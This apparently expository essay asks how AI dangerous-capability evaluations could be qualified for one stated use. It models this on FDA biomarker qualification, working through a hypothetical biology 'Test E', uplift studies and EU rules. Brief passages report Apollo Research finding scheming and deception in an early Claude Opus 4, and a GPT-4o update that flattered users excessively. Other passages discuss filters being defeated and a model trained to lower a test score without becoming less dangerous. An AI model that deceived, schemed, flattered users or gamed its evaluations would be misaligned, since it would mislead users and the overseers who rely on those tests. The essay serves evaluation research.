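An inconclusive result can still change a decision. On 22 May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections than any of its earlier models had, including classifiers to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and better security against theft of the model. Anthropic had ruled out the need for these protections in every earlier model. It could not do so for Claude Opus 4, so it adopted them without having established that they were required. In one of its trials, people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Plans written with the internet alone scored 25% on average, and those written with help from Claude Opus 4 scored 63%.

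The result mattered because the company's policy required it to rule out the danger before using only ordinary protections. Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released the same day, scored 42% in the same trial, and Anthropic released it with ordinary protections. Since the company treated the two models differently, the test results probably influenced its decision, although it had other reasons to think Opus was more capable. Nobody has published an answer on whether the extra protections prevented any harm.

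An evaluation like this can also stop being useful. Once the stronger protections became the default, another result of "cannot rule it out" could no longer change the plan. Only a clearly reassuring result or evidence of a much greater danger would have changed it, as with Claude Mythos 5.1.

Apollo Research also tested an early version of Claude Opus 4. It found so much scheming and deception that it advised against releasing that version, even for use inside Anthropic. Anthropic blamed most of the problem on the version's tendency to follow harmful instructions from whoever had set it up. The company corrected this in later training and released a different version. Apollo's result seems to have changed what the public received, but Apollo's contribution is hard to judge because Anthropic might have found and corrected the fault through its own tests.

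In April 2025, testers noticed a real fault in an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, but OpenAI had no rule for acting on their warning. Some expert testers said before the release that the model's behaviour felt "slightly off". The automated evaluations looked good and users in a small trial liked the new version, so OpenAI released it on 25 April. The update flattered people excessively and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive ideas, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. In its account of the episode, the company said that none of the evaluations it used to decide on releases covered this kind of flattery, and that going ahead had been the wrong call.

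### Evidence without an outcome trial

Developers can link evidence from separate studies, as medical evaluators do, but the ovarian trial shows that a plausible conclusion from linked evidence can be wrong. Screening found more cancers at stage I, and most women diagnosed at that stage survive, yet screening did not produce the expected reduction in deaths. The cancers it caught at stage I instead of later were probably more dangerous than those doctors usually find at that stage.

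The chain for Test E has a similar weak point. Even if studies show that the filters stop 95% of attempts to get round them, the filters will prevent most misuse only if people who want to misuse the model behave like the people in those studies. Someone with a serious plan may try hundreds of times. Researchers could strengthen the chain by testing two links together, in an uplift study where the filters are on and participants can try to defeat them.

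A developer could also compare decisions made with and without the score. It could give two panels of experts the files on 20 past models and include Test E's score in only one panel's copy, swapping the panels halfway through. Even panels with identical files will sometimes disagree, so the developer also needs a third panel that works without the score. If the panels with and without the score choose different safeguards for six models, and the panels without it disagree with each other on four, the score accounts for perhaps two of the six differences. Later uplift studies on those models could show which decisions were better. This would cost far less than an outcome trial, although experts may be bolder in an exercise than they would be with a real launch at stake.

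Japan's experience with neuroblastoma suggests that a company that stops using an evaluation could record whether its decisions change. If they don't, it can spend the money on something else.

### What is the information worth?

Health economists estimate the value of information by comparing the expected cost of the best decision without a test result with the expected cost of the best decision with it. Test E is again a useful example. Its sensitivity is 90%, its specificity is 95%, and there is a 10% chance that the model helps novices. Suppose that adding safeguards to a harmless model costs $1 million.

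| Cost of a miss | Best choice without the test | Expected cost without the test | Expected cost with the test | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | Ordinary safeguards | $500,000 | $95,000 | $405,000 |
| $50 million | Extra safeguards | $900,000 | $545,000 | $355,000 |
| $1 billion | Extra safeguards | $900,000 | $900,000 | $0 |

In the first row, a developer without the test takes a 10% chance of losing $5 million, an average loss of $500,000. With the test, it misses 1% of all models (costing $50,000 on average) and raises a false alarm on 4.5% (costing $45,000). The test is equally accurate in every row, but in the last row a miss is so expensive that the developer should add the safeguards even after a low score, so the test is worth nothing.

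A developer can also use the method to decide what to improve. In the first row, a perfect test would be worth only $95,000 more than the existing one. But if the result arrived after half of the harm had happened, the existing test's value would fall from $405,000 to $180,000. A developer whose results usually arrived that late would gain more from getting them before release than from perfecting the test.

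The weakness is that somebody has to put a value on a miss, and for a biological attack any figure is close to a guess. An economic model of the ovarian trial shows that this kind of analysis can be useful even when a central estimate is very uncertain. *Cost-effectiveness of screening for ovarian cancer amongst postmenopausal women* used the first 11 years of results, when the blood test seemed to reduce deaths slightly but not significantly. Over those 11 years alone, the harms of treating false positives and of treating cancers earlier outweighed the benefit. When the researchers projected the results over a lifetime, screening looked like good value at £8,864 per quality-adjusted life year, with an interval from £2,600 to £51,576. Using a value-of-information analysis, they found that the long-term effect on deaths was a major source of the uncertainty. The trial's researchers then measured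 that effect for several more years and found no significant reduction.

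## How do drug regulators qualify a biomarker for one stated use?

Under section 507 of the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the FDA can qualify a biomarker for one stated use, which means that drug developers and the agency's own reviewers may rely on it for that use. Evidence that a measurement is accurate and useful can take many years to gather, and qualification lets companies share that evidence instead of each proving the same measurement again for every new drug. Congress added section 507 in December 2016, but the FDA had run an earlier version of the programme since 2007.

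FDA's draft guidance for companies, *Biomarker Qualification* (2018), calls the stated use the "context of use." According to a paper from the Food and Drug Law Institute (FDLI, 2017), neither the agency nor a new company has to reconfirm the biomarker's validity within that context. Anyone who wants to use the biomarker differently has to make a new case for it.

Regulators also make two other decisions that are easy to confuse with qualification:

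| Decision | What it allows | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Qualification | One stated use of a biomarker in developing and reviewing drugs | Any drug developer |
| Clearance or approval of a test | Sale of the test for use in medical care | The test's manufacturer and its customers |
| Acceptance within a drug application | Use of a biomarker as evidence about one drug | Mainly the company that applied |

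None of these implies the others. For instance, the FDA could clear a PSA test for doctors to use without agreeing that a fall in PSA shows that a new cancer drug works.

FDA's *About Biomarkers and Qualification* adds that the agency qualifies a biomarker, not the method of measuring it. A company can therefore use a different blood test from the one in the original studies if the new test performs as well.

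### From letter of intent to decision

A developer makes three submissions to the FDA. In a letter of intent, the developer explains why drug developers need the biomarker and proposes a context of use. If the FDA accepts the letter, the developer submits a qualification plan for gathering the missing evidence, then reports the results in a full qualification package. The FDA aims to review the three submissions within three, six and 10 months respectively, but these targets aren't legally binding.

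The qualified use can be very specific. In November 2025 the agency qualified glutamate dehydrogenase (GLDH), an enzyme that leaks into the blood when the liver is damaged. Doctors usually watch for liver damage in drug trials by measuring other enzymes, but injured muscle releases some of those too, so a high reading in a trial for a muscle disease may not mean the drug has harmed the liver. FDA's *Drug Development Tool Qualification Determination* (2025), the letter announcing the decision, limits GLDH to trial participants whose levels of the usual enzymes are raised by muscle damage, when doctors suspect that a drug has also harmed the liver. Doctors must use it alongside the standard tests. FDA also warns in the letter that nobody has studied GLDH in patients who already have liver disease.

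### Evidence to match the risk

Under the FDA's draft guidance, developers first describe the need for the biomarker, including what existing tools cannot do. They then state the context of use, which includes the type of biomarker and, where relevant, its purpose, the stage of drug development, the people or animals it applies to, and the kinds of drug. Next, they describe the benefits of relying on the biomarker and the harm that would follow if it were wrong. No one can determine how much evidence is enough until these steps are complete.

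A liver safety marker such as GLDH can miss early damage, leaving trial participants on a drug that is hurting them, or give a false alarm, in which case a company may abandon a good drug. Using it with the standard tests reduces both risks. The FDA says it can accept more uncertainty when the benefits far outweigh the risks or when such precautions exist.

The evidence has to cover analytical and clinical validity. In the guidance, regulators ask for several independent sources of data and prefer studies designed for the purpose, though they accept that developers often have to reuse data from other trials. Developers who reuse data should finalize their analysis plan before they look at how the biomarker relates to the outcome. No minimum sensitivity, specificity or correlation applies to every biomarker.

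The FDA does not require a perfect reference standard. Researchers usually judge new markers of kidney damage against creatinine, a waste product in the blood, although it is not highly sensitive or specific for that damage. When the standard is this weak, the FDA considers all the available evidence together.

### Choosing participants and replacing outcomes

Some uses of a biomarker need far more evidence than others. In the 1980s, doctors knew that people who had frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die. Researchers could have used this to choose trial participants. Suppose a trial needs 100 deaths within a year to give a clear answer. It would need 2,000 participants if 5% of heart attack survivors die in that time, but only 1,000 if it enrolled just those with frequent extra beats and 10% of them die.

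This use of a marker is called enrichment. If the extra beats turn out to predict death poorly, the trial will have too few deaths, and researchers may have to recruit more people. The FDA suggests planning to recheck the required trial size partway through. The error wastes time and money, but the comparison between drug and placebo is still fair because researchers are counting deaths.

When researchers use a biomarker as a surrogate endpoint, they measure it instead of counting deaths and assume that a drug that improves it also helps patients. Many doctors made that assumption about extra heartbeats and prescribed drugs to suppress them.

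The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested the assumption. Researchers gave the drugs to heart attack survivors, then randomly assigned those whose extra beats went away to continue with a drug or switch to a placebo. Echt and colleagues reported the results for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, in 1991. After an average of 10 months, 63 of the 755 people on these drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%).

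If the researchers had measured only heart rhythm, the drugs would have looked successful because they suppressed the extra beats. But the drugs could also set off fatal rhythms, which the marker did not capture. The extra beats were useful for identifying who was at risk, but relying on them to guide treatment was disastrous. A developer that trained a model until it scored below 60 on Test E would run a similar risk, because the training might lower the score without making the model less useful to novices.

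To justify a surrogate endpoint, researchers have to show that patients with better readings do better and, across many trials, that the treatments that improve the marker most also improve outcomes most. Evidence for the first can be stronger than evidence for the second. AgencyIQ's *At Friends of Cancer Research meeting, excitement over novel cancer biomarkers* reports new data on fragments of tumour DNA in the blood. Patients whose levels fell tended to live longer, but the link between a treatment's effect on the DNA and its effect on survival was weaker. At the meeting, in February 2026, an FDA cancer specialist said the agency was not ready to approve drugs based on this measure.

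### Bone density as a surrogate endpoint

Bone density has a history similar to that of extra heartbeats. IFP's *Proxy Praxis*, an essay on how regulators validate endpoints, describes a trial in which fluoride made patients' bones denser without reducing fractures. Fluoride changes the chemistry of bone and makes it more brittle. Most other osteoporosis drugs act through the cells that break down and build bone, so density could still be a good surrogate for fractures in trials of those drugs.

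In 2013, a group of academics called SABRE set out to test whether a treatment's effect on bone density predicts its effect on fractures. They pooled data on more than 150,000 participants in 50 randomised trials. For both spine fractures and other fractures, differences in gains on at least one measure of density accounted for more than 65% of the variation between trials in how well the treatments prevented fractures (R² > 0.65).

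On 19 December 2025 the FDA (2025) qualified the percentage change in hip bone density after 24 months, measured by a type of X-ray scan, as a surrogate endpoint. Companies can use it in place of fractures in phase 3 trials (the large trials that usually come before approval) in post-menopausal women with osteoporosis who are at risk of fracture. It was the first surrogate endpoint qualified through the agency's biomarker programme.

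According to IFP, trials that count fractures typically need 10,000 to 16,000 people and can cost more than $500 million, while trials that measure bone density might need 500 to 1,000 people and cost less than $100 million. IFP also estimated that density trials would last less than 18 months, which now looks too optimistic because the qualified measure takes 24 months. Smaller trials are also less likely to reveal rare side effects. After a trial of more than 16,000 women, Merck dropped an osteoporosis drug that had prevented fractures, because an analysis found more strokes among women taking it.

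### AIM-NASH

On 8 December 2025 the FDA (2025) announced that it had qualified its first AI drug development tool, AIM-NASH. The software, made by PathAI, scores liver biopsies from people with MASH, a severe form of fatty liver disease formerly called NASH. Pathologists grade fat and inflammation from 0 to 3, swollen cells ("ballooning") from 0 to 2 and scarring from 0 to 4. Researchers use these scores in trials to decide who can take part and whether a drug has worked.

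Expert pathologists often disagree, especially about inflammation and ballooning, and training hasn't solved the problem. Trials therefore commonly have two pathologists score each biopsy, with a third to settle disagreements.

EMA's *Qualification opinion for Artificial Intelligence-Based Measurement of Non-alcoholic Steatohepatitis Histology* (2025), from the European Medicines Agency, describes how PathAI tested the software. It used a panel of this kind as the reference standard, then compared both AIM-NASH and individual pathologists with the panel. The measure of agreement was weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance:

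Weighted kappa = 1 − (average disagreement observed / average disagreement expected by chance)

If a pathologist's scarring scores differ from the panel's by 0.4 stages on average, and chance alone would give an average difference of 1.2 stages, weighted kappa is 1 − 0.4/1.2, or 0.67. PathAI decided in advance how far the software's agreement with the panel could fall below the pathologists' and still count as "non-inferior".

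The final study tested the tool as it would be used in trials. The tool was non-inferior to individual pathologists for scarring and fat, and superior for inflammation and ballooning, the features on which experts disagree most. The FDA summarised the evidence more cautiously, saying that assisted scores and individual pathologists' scores were similarly close to the expert consensus. In a press release, PathAI (2025) calls the tool "as accurate as a consensus of pathologists", but both regulators described a different comparison, of how close the tool and individual pathologists each came to the consensus.

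The reference standard was also a panel of experts, and PathAI had trained the scoring software on the judgements of 10 expert liver pathologists. The studies therefore show that the tool reproduces expert opinion consistently, but they cannot show whether a drug that improves these scores makes patients live longer. That depends on separate evidence about the scores. Doctors already used these scores in trials long before the software existed.

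The agreed European context of use is narrow. A single central pathologist may use AIM-NASH to help score biopsies in phase 2 and phase 3 MASH trials, to enrol patients and to judge outcomes. The pathologist must check that the sample is good enough, look for anything else of note, and accept or reject the tool's score for each of the four features. The laboratory must scan its slides on an Aperio AT2 scanner. PathAI's original proposal did not specify the scanner or require the pathologist to accept or reject each score.

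PathAI's *A New Path Forward* describes the American use in similar terms, but links the assessment of outcomes to accelerated approval, which lets a company market a drug based on a marker that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients, whereas ordinary approval requires a marker shown to predict that benefit. Neither qualification covers diagnosing patients outside trials.

The FDA says the pathologist remains fully responsible for the final interpretation and must review the whole slide image as well as the software's scores. This limits the harm from a software error, just as standard tests limit the harm from a wrong GLDH reading. It works only if pathologists reject bad scores. If a pathologist accepted every score, the software would be replacing their judgment, and neither agency qualified it for that use.

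### The European procedure

The EMA's committee on human medicines adopted its opinion in February 2025, about 20 months after PathAI's submission and more than nine months before the FDA's decision. PathAI had asked in 2021 for "qualification advice", which the EMA gives through its scientific advice group so that developers can find out whether their planned studies are suitable before running them. The American qualification plan has a similar purpose, but it is compulsory and needs the FDA's acceptance.

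The EMA also opened a draft opinion to public comment for seven weeks, then published a 71-page document containing the evidence and its reasoning. The FDA's letter on GLDH is two pages long and refers readers to an online database for the details.

Software changes more easily than a protein in the blood, so the EMA's opinion covers only the current, "locked" version of AIM-NASH. A major change, such as adding a lot of new training data, may require a new qualification. There is no procedure for approving smaller changes, so any drug company that uses an updated version must document and justify those changes in its own application. With each update, drug companies could therefore have to repeat some of the proof that qualification was supposed to make unnecessary.

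### Has the programme worked?

The FDA has qualified few biomarkers. Pink Sheet's *PDUFA VIII Could Boost US FDA Biomarker Qualification Program Resources, Incentives* counted 11 qualified biomarkers and 63 biomarker projects in development as of 1 January 2026. Eight of the 11 went through the process that existed before the 2016 law. The other three, GLDH, AIM-NASH and bone density, were qualified in the last two months of 2025 and were the first since 2018.

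| Biomarker | Earlier steps | Final decision |
|---|---|---|
| GLDH | Full package received December 2023 | November 2025, after 23 months against a target of 10 |
| AIM-NASH | Letter of intent April 2020 | December 2025, more than five and a half years later |
| Hip bone density | Project began 2013, letter of intent 2018 | December 2025, almost a year after the promised date |

The FDA causes only part of the delay. *Modernizing the FDA Biomarker Qualification Program* (2026), a white paper from the US advocacy group Friends of Cancer Research, reports that the agency often overruns its targets by about three months on letters of intent and seven months on qualification plans. But developers take a median of 32 months to write the plan, and 47 months if the biomarker is a surrogate endpoint. SABRE spent years finding trial data and negotiating for access to it, although companies had already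 collected everything it needed.

Money is another obstacle. Companies pay fees that help fund the FDA's review of their drugs, but no such fees are set aside for qualification. Pink Sheet reports that the agency has admitted to delays when staff shortages leave its specialists unavailable. Developers have little reason to fund qualification themselves, because their competitors can use a qualified biomarker for free. SABRE operated on about $2 million over more than a decade, some of it from the National Dairy Council.

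PathAI had a stronger motive because it owns its software, but it still couldn't be sure of a market after such a long wait. The FDA has since accepted a letter of intent for a non-invasive measure of MASH that could replace liver biopsies altogether. Acceptance only allows the company that submitted the letter to start on a plan, but if the measure succeeds, trials will have fewer biopsies for AIM-NASH to score.

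The count of 11 understates how much the FDA relies on biomarkers, because many companies prefer to persuade the agency to accept a biomarker for a single drug. This can be faster and lets them keep their data private. FDA's *Table of Surrogate Endpoints That Were the Basis of Drug Approval* lists measures accepted this way. In July 2025, the agency let one company, Entera Bio, plan its main osteoporosis trial around bone density while SABRE was still waiting for an answer. The decision helped Entera Bio but weakened the case for spending years on qualification.

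The more damaging criticism is that the reviewers of a particular drug may still question a qualified biomarker. Friends of Cancer Research found that companies are unsure whether reviewers will rely on a qualification or ask for more evidence. It points to the FDA's similar programme for clinical outcome assessments, such as symptom questionnaires, where drug developers rarely use the qualified assessments as the main measure in trials that support approval. If the same is true of biomarkers, faster qualification reviews would not be enough.

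### Proposals for qualification in tiers

Under the present system a biomarker is either qualified for a use or not. Friends of Cancer Research proposes four tiers instead:

| Tier | What the developer has shown | What others could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool validation | The method measures reliably | Collect data in trials |
| 2. Exploratory recognition | The biomarker is biologically plausible and has some early clinical support | Explore its value further |
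| 3. Development qualification | It is associated with the outcome that matters | Choose participants or monitor safety; use it as a surrogate endpoint only within a particular drug programme |
| 4. Full qualification | It performs consistently across studies | Rely on it for a stated use in any programme, including as a surrogate endpoint |

A developer could enter at whichever tier its evidence supported. In the 1980s, extra heartbeats might have reached tier 3 for choosing trial participants, but the results of CAST would have kept them out of tier 4, where they would have served as a surrogate endpoint.

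The proposal would also separate the measuring tool from the biomarker. Tala Fakhouri, a former FDA official, argued at the February meeting that the agency should qualify a measurement method once and then require each company to show only that the result is meaningful for the disease it is studying. A small technology firm could then get its method qualified without running clinical trials.

The FDA's 2018 guidance already lets developers start with a limited use and widen it later. According to the white paper, developers lack clear instructions on how to do this without repeating much of the process. The agency could fix that with new guidance, but formal tiers would need a change in the law. Most of the working group behind the paper came from drug companies, and one member worked for PathAI, so its members would gain from an easier route. Companies might also advertise a tier 1 tool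 as "FDA-recognised", and buyers might take this as proof that it was useful.

Regulators dispute part of this account. Duke-Margolis' *Advancing Biomarker Utilization in Regulatory Review*, a policy roadmap prepared for a workshop in July 2026, reports their view that decisions about a biomarker may differ because the uses, diseases, types of drug, evidence or risks differ. They were responding to complaints about reviews of individual drugs, not about qualification, but the same explanation could apply when a company uses a qualified biomarker near the limits of its stated context. Fluoride supports their view, because a reviewer would be right to trust bone density for most osteoporosis drugs but reject it for fluoride.

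But companies can't easily tell a justified difference from an inconsistent one unless the FDA explains its decisions. Duke-Margolis recommends that the agency publish more case examples, including drugs that won accelerated approval on a surrogate endpoint and later failed to show a benefit to patients.

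## What would an AI evaluation qualified for one stated use look like?

If a regulator qualified an AI evaluation, any developer could use its results for one stated decision without first proving that the evaluation works. The FDA's Medical Device Development Tool (MDDT) programme comes close to this, since it qualifies tools for testing medical devices, including datasets for testing AI software. Such a dataset would be used to measure AI, whereas AIM-NASH, the liver biopsy software, does the measuring itself.

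### A dataset for testing pathology software

FDA scientists and outside collaborators set out to qualify a dataset for checking software that estimates how densely immune cells have moved into the tissue around a breast tumour. This density helps doctors predict how some patients will fare. In the context of use that Dudgeon and colleagues proposed, companies would use the dataset to assess their software's accuracy. The dataset would contain stained slides from breast cancer needle biopsies, digital images of the slides, and density estimates that pathologists made at a microscope.

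The proposed statement has no pass mark. A company would still have to show that its software was accurate enough for its purpose, and supply data on any group of patients that the dataset left out. But it would not have to find slides, recruit pathologists or negotiate a study design from scratch, which would help small firms most. The FDA could also compare products on the same cases. The team considered restricting access to the dataset through written agreements or closed computing environments, to stop developers from training software on the answers.

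The pilot used 64 slides from a single institution in Brussels, and one pathologist marked ten square regions on each. Nineteen pathologists judged whether a region was suitable for measurement and, if it was, estimated the density from 0 to 100%. They made 1,645 evaluations, about 2.6 per region against a target of five.

Averaging the pathologists' differing estimates gives a single reference value but hides the disagreement. Suppose the software estimates a density of 30%, and three pathologists say 10%, 30% and 50%. The software's error is zero against their average, but its errors against the individual pathologists are 20, 0 and 20 points, which gives a root mean squared error of √((400 + 0 + 400) / 3), or about 16 points. Dudgeon and colleagues are developing methods that compare the software with each pathologist, so that its reported accuracy reflects uncertainty in the reference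 standard.

Most of the slides also had few immune cells, which left the upper part of the range thinly covered. The team planned to balance the final dataset across the range, take slides from at least three sites, and give pathologists better training and perhaps a proficiency test.

In May 2026 that final dataset was still in preparation. FDA published the pilot data that month in a catalogue of research tools. By then the data included 7,898 density estimates for the same 640 regions. The agency offers them for developing statistical methods and warns of high variability among the pathologists. The catalogue entry lists the final dataset only as a future addition, although FDA's undated web page for the project still gives MDDT qualification as the aim. Six years after the pilot began, a team that included FDA scientists was still working on the reference standard for one narrow measurement,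 so this part of the work will probably be slow for developers of AI evaluations too.

### The FDA's seven steps

A second precedent covers AI models that companies use to produce evidence about drugs. FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), a draft from January of that year, sets out seven steps for deciding whether to trust such a model:

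1. Define the question that the model will help to answer.
2. Define the context of use, including any other evidence that will count towards the answer.
3. Assess the model risk.
4. Plan how to establish the model's credibility in that context.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Document the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for the context of use.

Model risk in step 3 combines model influence, which is how much the model's output counts relative to the other evidence, and decision consequence, which is how much harm a wrong decision could do. The FDA illustrates them with two hypothetical drugs. Drug A can cause a life-threatening reaction, and an AI model alone decides which trial participants can go home after a dose instead of staying in hospital for 24 hours. Both influence and consequence are high, so the model risk is high. Drug B comes in vials,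 and an AI system checks how full each one is. A wrong volume could lead to dosing errors, so the consequence is high. But the manufacturer also measures a sample of vials from every batch, so the influence is low and the model risk is medium.

The higher the risk, the stricter the performance criteria and the more detail the FDA expects about the model, its data and its testing.

The framework would assess the credibility of Test E rather than of the AI model that takes it. If a low score alone were enough to release a model with ordinary safeguards, Test E would resemble the software for Drug A. If the developer also needed other evidence, Test E would be closer to the software for Drug B.

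The guidance is not binding, and the FDA's website still listed it as a draft in June 2026. The next month, Bilodeau (2026) reported in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* that the commissioner, the chief AI officer and the acting chief information officer had all left the agency. The acting commissioner said AI remained a top priority, but Tala Fakhouri, a contact for the draft when she worked at the FDA, said it was unclear who now leads the agency's AI work.

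### A specimen statement for Test E

The statement below is an invented example of a context of use for Test E. No regulator or company has adopted it, and each number in it would need evidence.

| Element | Statement |
|---|---|
| Evaluation | Test E, version 1: 150 unpublished questions, three set-ups, three graders, one run |
| Question of interest | Does this model need extra biology safeguards at release? |
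| Systems covered | General-purpose models that answer in text and that the developer runs on its own servers |
| Elicitation required | A helpful-only version of the model, with every tool that users will have; prompts tuned on separate questions; some prompts written by novices |
| Decision supported | Adding filters on some biology requests, and identity checks for researchers who need fuller access |
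| Cut-off | A score of 55 or more, which is 60 minus the 5-point margin of error |
| Other evidence | A high score is enough to require the safeguards; a low score is not enough to omit them |
| Excluded uses | Declaring a model safe; removing existing safeguards; judging help to trained biologists; ranking companies; serving as a training target |
| Expiry | Six months after the latest uplift study that supports the statement |
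| Events that trigger requalification | Leaked questions; new graders; a new elicitation method that raises scores by more than 5 points; an uplift study that contradicts the score; models that can operate laboratory equipment |
| If qualification is withdrawn | Developers review every current release that relied on Test E |

With this design, a model whose true average is exactly 60 would score below 55 only about 3% of the time. But the design would also produce more false positives, since a model with a true average of 55 would get the extra safeguards about half the time.

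The statement covers only models on the developer's own servers because people who download a model can remove its safeguards. It rules out training on Test E because training can improve a score without improving the outcome the score stands for, which is also why heart rhythm failed as a surrogate endpoint. The six-month expiry matches METR's proposal for about two uplift trials a year, though models may change too fast even for that.

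### What evidence would the statement need?

Under step 4 of the FDA's framework, the developer would set the criteria before collecting the data. The table gives examples.

| Claim | Study | Criterion set in advance |
|---|---|---|
| The score is reproducible | Two teams test the same ten models, each with its own set-ups and graders | Scores within 6 points of each other for at least nine models |
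| The graders mark correctly | Experienced laboratory teachers mark 200 answers, including extra borderline ones | Average marks within 3 points |
| Elicitation comes close to the model's full ability | Outside specialists spend two weeks trying to raise the score | No gain above 5 points |
| High scores go with real help to novices | Uplift studies on randomly chosen models, most of them near the cut-off, by staff who do not know the scores | A minimum sensitivity and specificity, with confidence intervals |
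| The safeguards reduce that help | An uplift study with the filters on, in which participants may try to defeat them | Most of the benefit to novices disappears |
| The score improves decisions | Expert panels choose safeguards with and without it | More choices that later uplift studies support |

A developer could finish the first three studies in a few months, but the uplift studies would take much longer and cost far more. The laboratory trial of novices cost $1.9 million. At that price, eight uplift studies on borderline models would cost about $15 million, though shared control groups would reduce the total. Five developers could split the cost and all use the result, which is the main practical argument for qualifying one evaluation instead of letting each company validate its own.

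### Triggering safeguards and declaring a model safe

The amount of evidence Test E needs depends on which decision its score supports. Suppose again that a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, which puts the action threshold at about 2%. A developer who starts at a probability of 1% would normally leave the safeguards out, so a high score must raise the probability above the threshold to justify adding them. A developer who starts at 10% would normally add them, so a low score must bring the probability below the threshold to justify leaving them out.

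| Use of the score | Starting probability | Accuracy needed | Smallest error-free record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger extra safeguards | 1% | Specificity of 55%, if sensitivity is 90% | 5 harmless models, all with low scores |
| Justify ordinary safeguards | 10% | Sensitivity of 83%, if specificity is 95% | 16 dangerous models, all with high scores |
| Justify ordinary safeguards | 40% | Sensitivity of 97%, if specificity is 95% | 104 dangerous models, all with high scores |

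The last column gives the number of models that would establish the accuracy with 95% confidence if Test E made no mistakes on them, assuming the other accuracy figure is known. The calculation uses the same reasoning as the rule of three. Five harmless models are easy to find. Developers may not have 16 models that uplift studies have shown to be dangerous, and they certainly don't have 104.

Poor elicitation also affects the two uses differently. If testers use a clumsy prompt and the model still scores 80, the developer has good reason to add safeguards. If the model scores 40, the prompt may be the cause. To rely on the low score, the developer has to show that other people, even those with more time and better tools, are unlikely to get much better performance from the model.

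Declaring a model safe would take still more evidence. Even perfect evidence that the model gives novices no help in biology would not show how much it helps experts, how capable it is at cyberattacks or how it behaves when acting on its own. It would therefore make sense to qualify Test E first as a trigger for safeguards and widen its use later, as the FDA allows for biomarkers.

### What the European Union requires

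The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) contains the closest thing to an official standard for such evaluations. It is a voluntary way for companies to comply with the EU's AI Act, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), companies may also show compliance by other means, and the Commission's enforcement powers were due to begin on 2 August 2026.

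The Code's safety chapter requires companies that sign it to run evaluations with internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. An evaluation has internal validity if its results are not caused by flaws in the test, and external validity if they are a good guide to how the model behaves outside the test. It is reproducible if repeating it under the same conditions gives consistent results. Together, these requirements are largely equivalent to analytical and predictive validity.

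The rules on elicitation are more specific. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), signatories must use methods that are at least state of the art and that match both what people intent on misuse could do and how the company expects people to use the model. Testers might give the model more computing time, add tools or train it further. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) adds that companies must normally bring in independent evaluators and give them adequate access, including to the versions of the model with the fewest safeguards.

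A developer who met these requirements would have much of the evidence needed for Test E's statement. But the Code applies the requirements to each company's assessment of its own model. It has no procedure for a regulator to qualify an evaluation once, for one use, and let other companies rely on it.

Companies can't get the evidence from popular general benchmarks either. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to sort 194,955 questions from six benchmarks, including MMLU and Humanity's Last Exam, by the 13 capabilities and nine tendencies that the Code lists.

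| Item in the Code | Questions |
|---|---|
| Tendency to hallucinate (state falsehoods as fact) | 104,640 |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | 31 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities | 17 |
| Autonomy | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Self-replication or self-improvement | 0 |
| Automated AI research | 0 |

Three of the 13 capabilities had no questions, and another seven, including the three with low counts in the table, had only a token number. Hallucination had many questions, but most came from MMLU and test for hallucination only in the sense that a wrong answer is false.

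The choice of benchmarks explains part of the gap. Prandi and colleagues found that OpenAI and Anthropic also report results on specialised biology tests from SecureBio, but left those tests out of their count. The study therefore shows that general benchmarks rarely test for these dangers, not that developers have no tests for them. The model's sorting may also be unreliable for rare categories. Experts checked it on 597 questions and generally agreed with it, but if only one question in 11,000 concerns weapons, a sample of that size would probably contain none. Still, the conclusion would change only if the model had missed hundreds of such questions.

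Coverage is also an easy standard to meet. A company could write 10,000 new biology questions and fill the gap in the table without learning whether the scores predict anything.

### Validity belongs to a use

Mukundan and colleagues argue that validity has to be established for a particular claim and use. People often treat it instead as a property of a benchmark's questions. The paper gives the example of software that accurately predicts how long employees will stay in a job. An employer who sees a low prediction for an applicant might conclude that the person lacks diligence and reject them. But people also leave jobs because of bad conditions or better offers, so the conclusion about diligence needs its own evidence, even though the prediction may be sound.

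They propose that institutions write a "Validity Case", which links a claim to its evidence and to the uses the evidence permits. It also sets out what happens if the evidence fails: a narrower use, more evidence, withdrawal of the claim, or a review of the decisions that relied on it. The last row of Test E's statement follows this idea. A developer that released a model because of a faulty test would have as much reason to review the release as an employer would to reconsider the applicant.

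Some developers of AI evaluations already limit their claims to stated uses. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (Reynolds, 2026) presents 18 items that test whether a model can tell a real instruction from one that appears in a quotation or document. Reynolds offers them for diagnosing problems with test items, graders and particular models. He rules out using them alone to certify a model for release, rank companies or give a general safety score, because each of those uses would need its own evidence.

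His pilot shows how much the use matters. Three models answered the 18 items, and an automated judge assessed the 54 answers. The judge agreed with Reynolds on 67% to 98% of the answers, depending on the type of label. But most answers were unproblematic, so a judge that always chose the most common label would have done about as well. On the few answers that Reynolds had labelled as risky, the automated judge never gave the same label, so a company deciding on a release could not rely on the overall agreement. The labels were provisional and came from one person, so the pilot is weak evidence about automated judges in general.

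Developers don't have to start again for every new use, because some evidence can carry over. If two teams get the same scores from Test E, that remains true whether a company uses the scores to add safeguards or a government uses them to track progress, provided that they test similar models in the same way. Each new use does need evidence that the score predicts the relevant outcome and improves the decision. The proposal to qualify biomarkers in tiers similarly separates the measuring tool from what its results mean.

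### Can a general-purpose model have a context of use?

The context-of-use statement for Test E limits developers to using the score for one decision about one danger, and leaves the model's uses open. Such a statement can therefore be written even for a general-purpose model, which people use to write software, plan holidays and study biology, while GLDH, the liver enzyme, has one narrow job in drug trials.

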